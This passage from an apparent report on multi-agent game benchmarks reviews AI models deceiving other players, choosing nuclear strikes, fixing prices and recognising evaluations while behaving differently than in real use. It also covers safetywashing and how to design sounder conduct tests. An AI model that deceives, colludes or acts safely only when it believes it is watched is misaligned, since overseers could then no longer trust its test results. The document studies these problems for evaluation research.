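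We also don't know how often other agents had the same weapons and the same reason to use them, but didn't use them. We can't tell from CivBench's measures, because they cover scores, monitoring and whether agents carry out their plans. They record a peaceful defeat and a defeat with a nuclear strike as the same result.

A better test could start from the point in the game just before the strike. Researchers could replay that moment many times with several models, then add a peaceful option that is as likely as the bomb to stop France. If a model still preferred the bomb, trying to win would not fully explain its choice. Researchers could also tell the agent that its government wants to avoid civilian deaths. If that one sentence stopped the strikes, the original behaviour would mainly reflect how the model understood its task.

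Results from a simulated crisis are somewhat more worrying because the setting is closer to a real decision. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a researcher who found that Claude and Gemini in particular treated nuclear weapons as legitimate strategic options and discussed their use mostly in practical rather than moral terms. But models may also treat a simulated crisis as a game.

*Four Bridges* (2026) measures deception in a game where one agent has information that the others lack. All eight models deceived the other players at least sometimes, and the average rate was 73%. The rates ranged from 6% to 100% although the incentives were the same, so the game alone can't explain the differences between models. When the other players knew that someone was better informed, but not who, six of the eight models deceived less. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived at a high rate.

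There is some evidence that such games measure something more general. Two methods that other researchers had developed to make models more honest in other settings also reduced deception in *Four Bridges*. Training on games can also change how models behave elsewhere. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on three games in which some players hide their role, as in Werewolf. The trained models more often accused players they knew to be innocent. On a separate test of lying, they told fewer outright falsehoods but concealed and equivocated more. Rewarding a model for thousands of lies may change its character, even though a single lie in a game of Werewolf is weak evidence of what that character is.

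### Would the model behave the same way in real use?

Good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use if the model can tell the two apart. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $m_T$ when it believes it is in a test and at rate $m_R$ when it believes the situation is real. It recognises tests as tests with probability $r$, and mistakes real use for a test with probability $f$. If nothing else matters, its rates of misbehaviour are

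$$\text{in tests: } r\,m_T + (1-r)\,m_R, \qquad \text{in real use: } f\,m_T + (1-f)\,m_R,$$

and the difference between real use and tests is

$$(r-f)(m_R - m_T).$$

For example, a model with $r = 0.8$, $f = 0.2$, $m_T = 1\%$ and $m_R = 10\%$ would misbehave in 2.8% of tests but in 8.2% of real cases. The difference disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same in both.

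Current models can tell tests from real use fairly well when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They showed a model each transcript and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

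Li and colleagues then calculated how often a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. They treat these results as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests without being asked. Their transcripts of real use come from public sources, so the numbers might differ for a company's own traffic.

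A model may recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Searching the transcripts only for such remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

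Some developers do search for such remarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). The report adds that silence doesn't prove the model is unaware. Researchers who can see inside a model can also examine its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

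It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. In one experiment cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Other studies found that models which mention being tested also tend to behave more safely, but this is only a correlation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) stresses that a model can register the difference internally without acting on it. A superficial change in format can also alter behaviour even if the model has no general idea of a test. The UK institute's work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be an example. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question.

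Li and colleagues point out that recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it knows that its actions there have no consequences. This could apply to the destruction of Toulouse and to GPT-6 Astra's download of Stardust, which happened in a public contest rather than in someone's business.

Games are probably among the easiest tests for a model to recognise, because few real users ask a model to command units in a strategy game. An abstract game may also make a model look more selfish than it would be in a situation with real people. *GT-HarmBench* normally presents its scenarios as stories in ordinary language. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the models more self-interested. When they saw only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, with no story, they made the selfish choice about 91% of the time.

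The kind of story used to present a game also affects cooperation. In *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raised cooperation by 31 percentage points, even though the payoffs were the same. That estimate is rough because it relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications.

*The Evaluation Differential* proposes narrowing the claim to address these gaps. Testers would say that a model cooperated in games it could recognise as tests, rather than call it cooperative. This is more accurate but less useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. To justify a broader claim, researchers would have to compare the same models in simulations and in real use, and Hammond and colleagues call for such studies.

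### Safety scores that track capability

Even a benchmark with "safety" in its name may mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. Their method for language models has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
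2. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the variation.
3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If no two models tie, it is

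$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank 1st, 3rd, 2nd, 5th and 4th for safety. Four of them are off by one place, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

Here are some of the results. A positive number means that more capable models got better safety scores.

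| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

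Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

A high correlation means that the score will probably rise as models improve, even if nobody works on safety. The property may still be important. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since a score based on coin tosses would have no correlation with anything.

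MACHIAVELLI is the most similar to the eight cases because its agents also act in games. It and the sycophancy test measure what models tend to do, whereas ETHICS measures what they know. Ren and colleagues suggest that this distinction may explain the different results, but warn against relying on it without checking the correlation.

Later work supports the idea that how a model behaves doesn't depend simply on how capable it is. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their place in a popular ranking of chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of that ranking but among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet also ranked high and was safer than most models of similar strength.

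In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied safety benchmarks for agents, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models, but shrank to −0.16 when they extended the comparison to 40, so even its direction is uncertain.

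The safety benchmarks also gave conflicting results. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. It had the second-worst score on InjecAgent, which tests whether they follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Both scores may be accurate, since the benchmarks test different behaviours, but a developer who looked at only one could badly misjudge the model.

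Wang and colleagues also show that comparisons of only a few models are unreliable. Scores on two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Many studies of multi-agent games compare fewer than ten models.

Coordination scores are designed to measure capability. A company that presented a better result in Alem or the mazes as progress in safety would have to show which accidents the improvement prevents, and that the same skill doesn't make other harms easier to cause.

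### What these tests are good for

Some faults appear only when several agents interact. A lone philosopher always gets both forks, so no single-agent test could have revealed DPBench's deadlocks. The two agents on the computing cluster each reported success, and only the combination of their work was wrong. Yet developers test AI systems mostly in isolation, according to Hammond and colleagues.

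Small faults can also add up, so an error rate that is acceptable for one agent may be too high for a chain of agents. Suppose ten agents pass a document along a chain, each introduces an error 2% of the time, and no agent corrects the errors. Then $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of the finished documents contain at least one error.

Researchers can find such faults in games without hurting anyone, and at low cost compared with an accident in a real company. A full game in CivBench, one of the more expensive benchmarks, costs $31 to $229 in fees and takes two to eight hours. Researchers can also change one rule, restart from the same position and see what difference it makes, which is rarely possible with real customers. When they publish complete logs, as Andrews and colleagues did, others can check the results or look for different problems without rerunning the games.

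Failures in these tests are usually more informative than successes. If copies of a model repeatedly deadlock over five forks, we shouldn't assume that they will share a company's servers without trouble. But copies that never deadlock may still fail when there are more agents, different tools or an incentive to cheat. Remedies, such as an extra round of messages before agents act, are also worth trying in simple games before more realistic systems.

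### What a test of conduct would need

A benchmark that supports a claim about safety would need to be rather different from most of the eight cases. The two sellers can serve as an example.

The harmful option has to offer the agent an advantage, and there has to be an acceptable alternative. Price-fixing raises each seller's profit from $20 to $30, but honest sellers still make money. Researchers could vary the extra profit to find out how much it takes before a model fixes prices. They should also vary the instructions. An agent told only to maximize profit may fix prices because it is following that instruction, so researchers should tell it to follow the law in a second version and leave the choice to the agent in a third.

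The score needs to include how the buyers fare, even though they make no strategic decisions. Otherwise the benchmark would again reward the sellers for cheating them. The buyers' losses also measure how serious the harm is, which a count of violations doesn't.

Each model should play with unfamiliar partners as well as copies of itself. One partner could propose a higher price, and another could refuse every such proposal. Testers could then tell whether a model starts a conspiracy, only goes along with one, or reports the offer.

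Researchers also need to know whether a model could do the harmful thing if it tried. They can find out by telling it to fix prices in a separate set of runs:

| | Fixes prices when free to choose | Fixes prices when told to | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Stronger model | 20% | 100% | 20% |

In this invented example, the weaker model does less harm mainly because it usually fails. The last column is a rough estimate of how often each model attempts harm, assuming it is equally competent in both sets of runs. The weaker model attempts it more often, and a better harness could make more of those attempts succeed. Without the second set of runs, the weaker model would look safer.

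Logs of messages and actions also help, because they show failed attempts that a score can miss. AgentHarm, for instance, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The logs should also show whether an agent did anything at all. On R-Judge, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, models must recognise unsafe behaviour in transcripts. Always answering "unsafe" gives a score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models scored. DPBench's fairness score has a similar weakness, since it gives full marks to groups in which no agent ever eats. Testing an agent that does nothing, or always gives the same answer, would expose such problems.

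Researchers could try to reduce the effect of models recognizing a test by putting the same choice into a realistic business task with emails, invoices and routine work. Afterwards they could ask the model whether it thought the situation was real, and compare its behavior in the two versions.

Finally, rare harm takes many runs to find. If a model fixes prices in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no price fixing. After 20 runs without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without harm, but most of the experiments in the eight cases had between 5 and 100 runs per condition.
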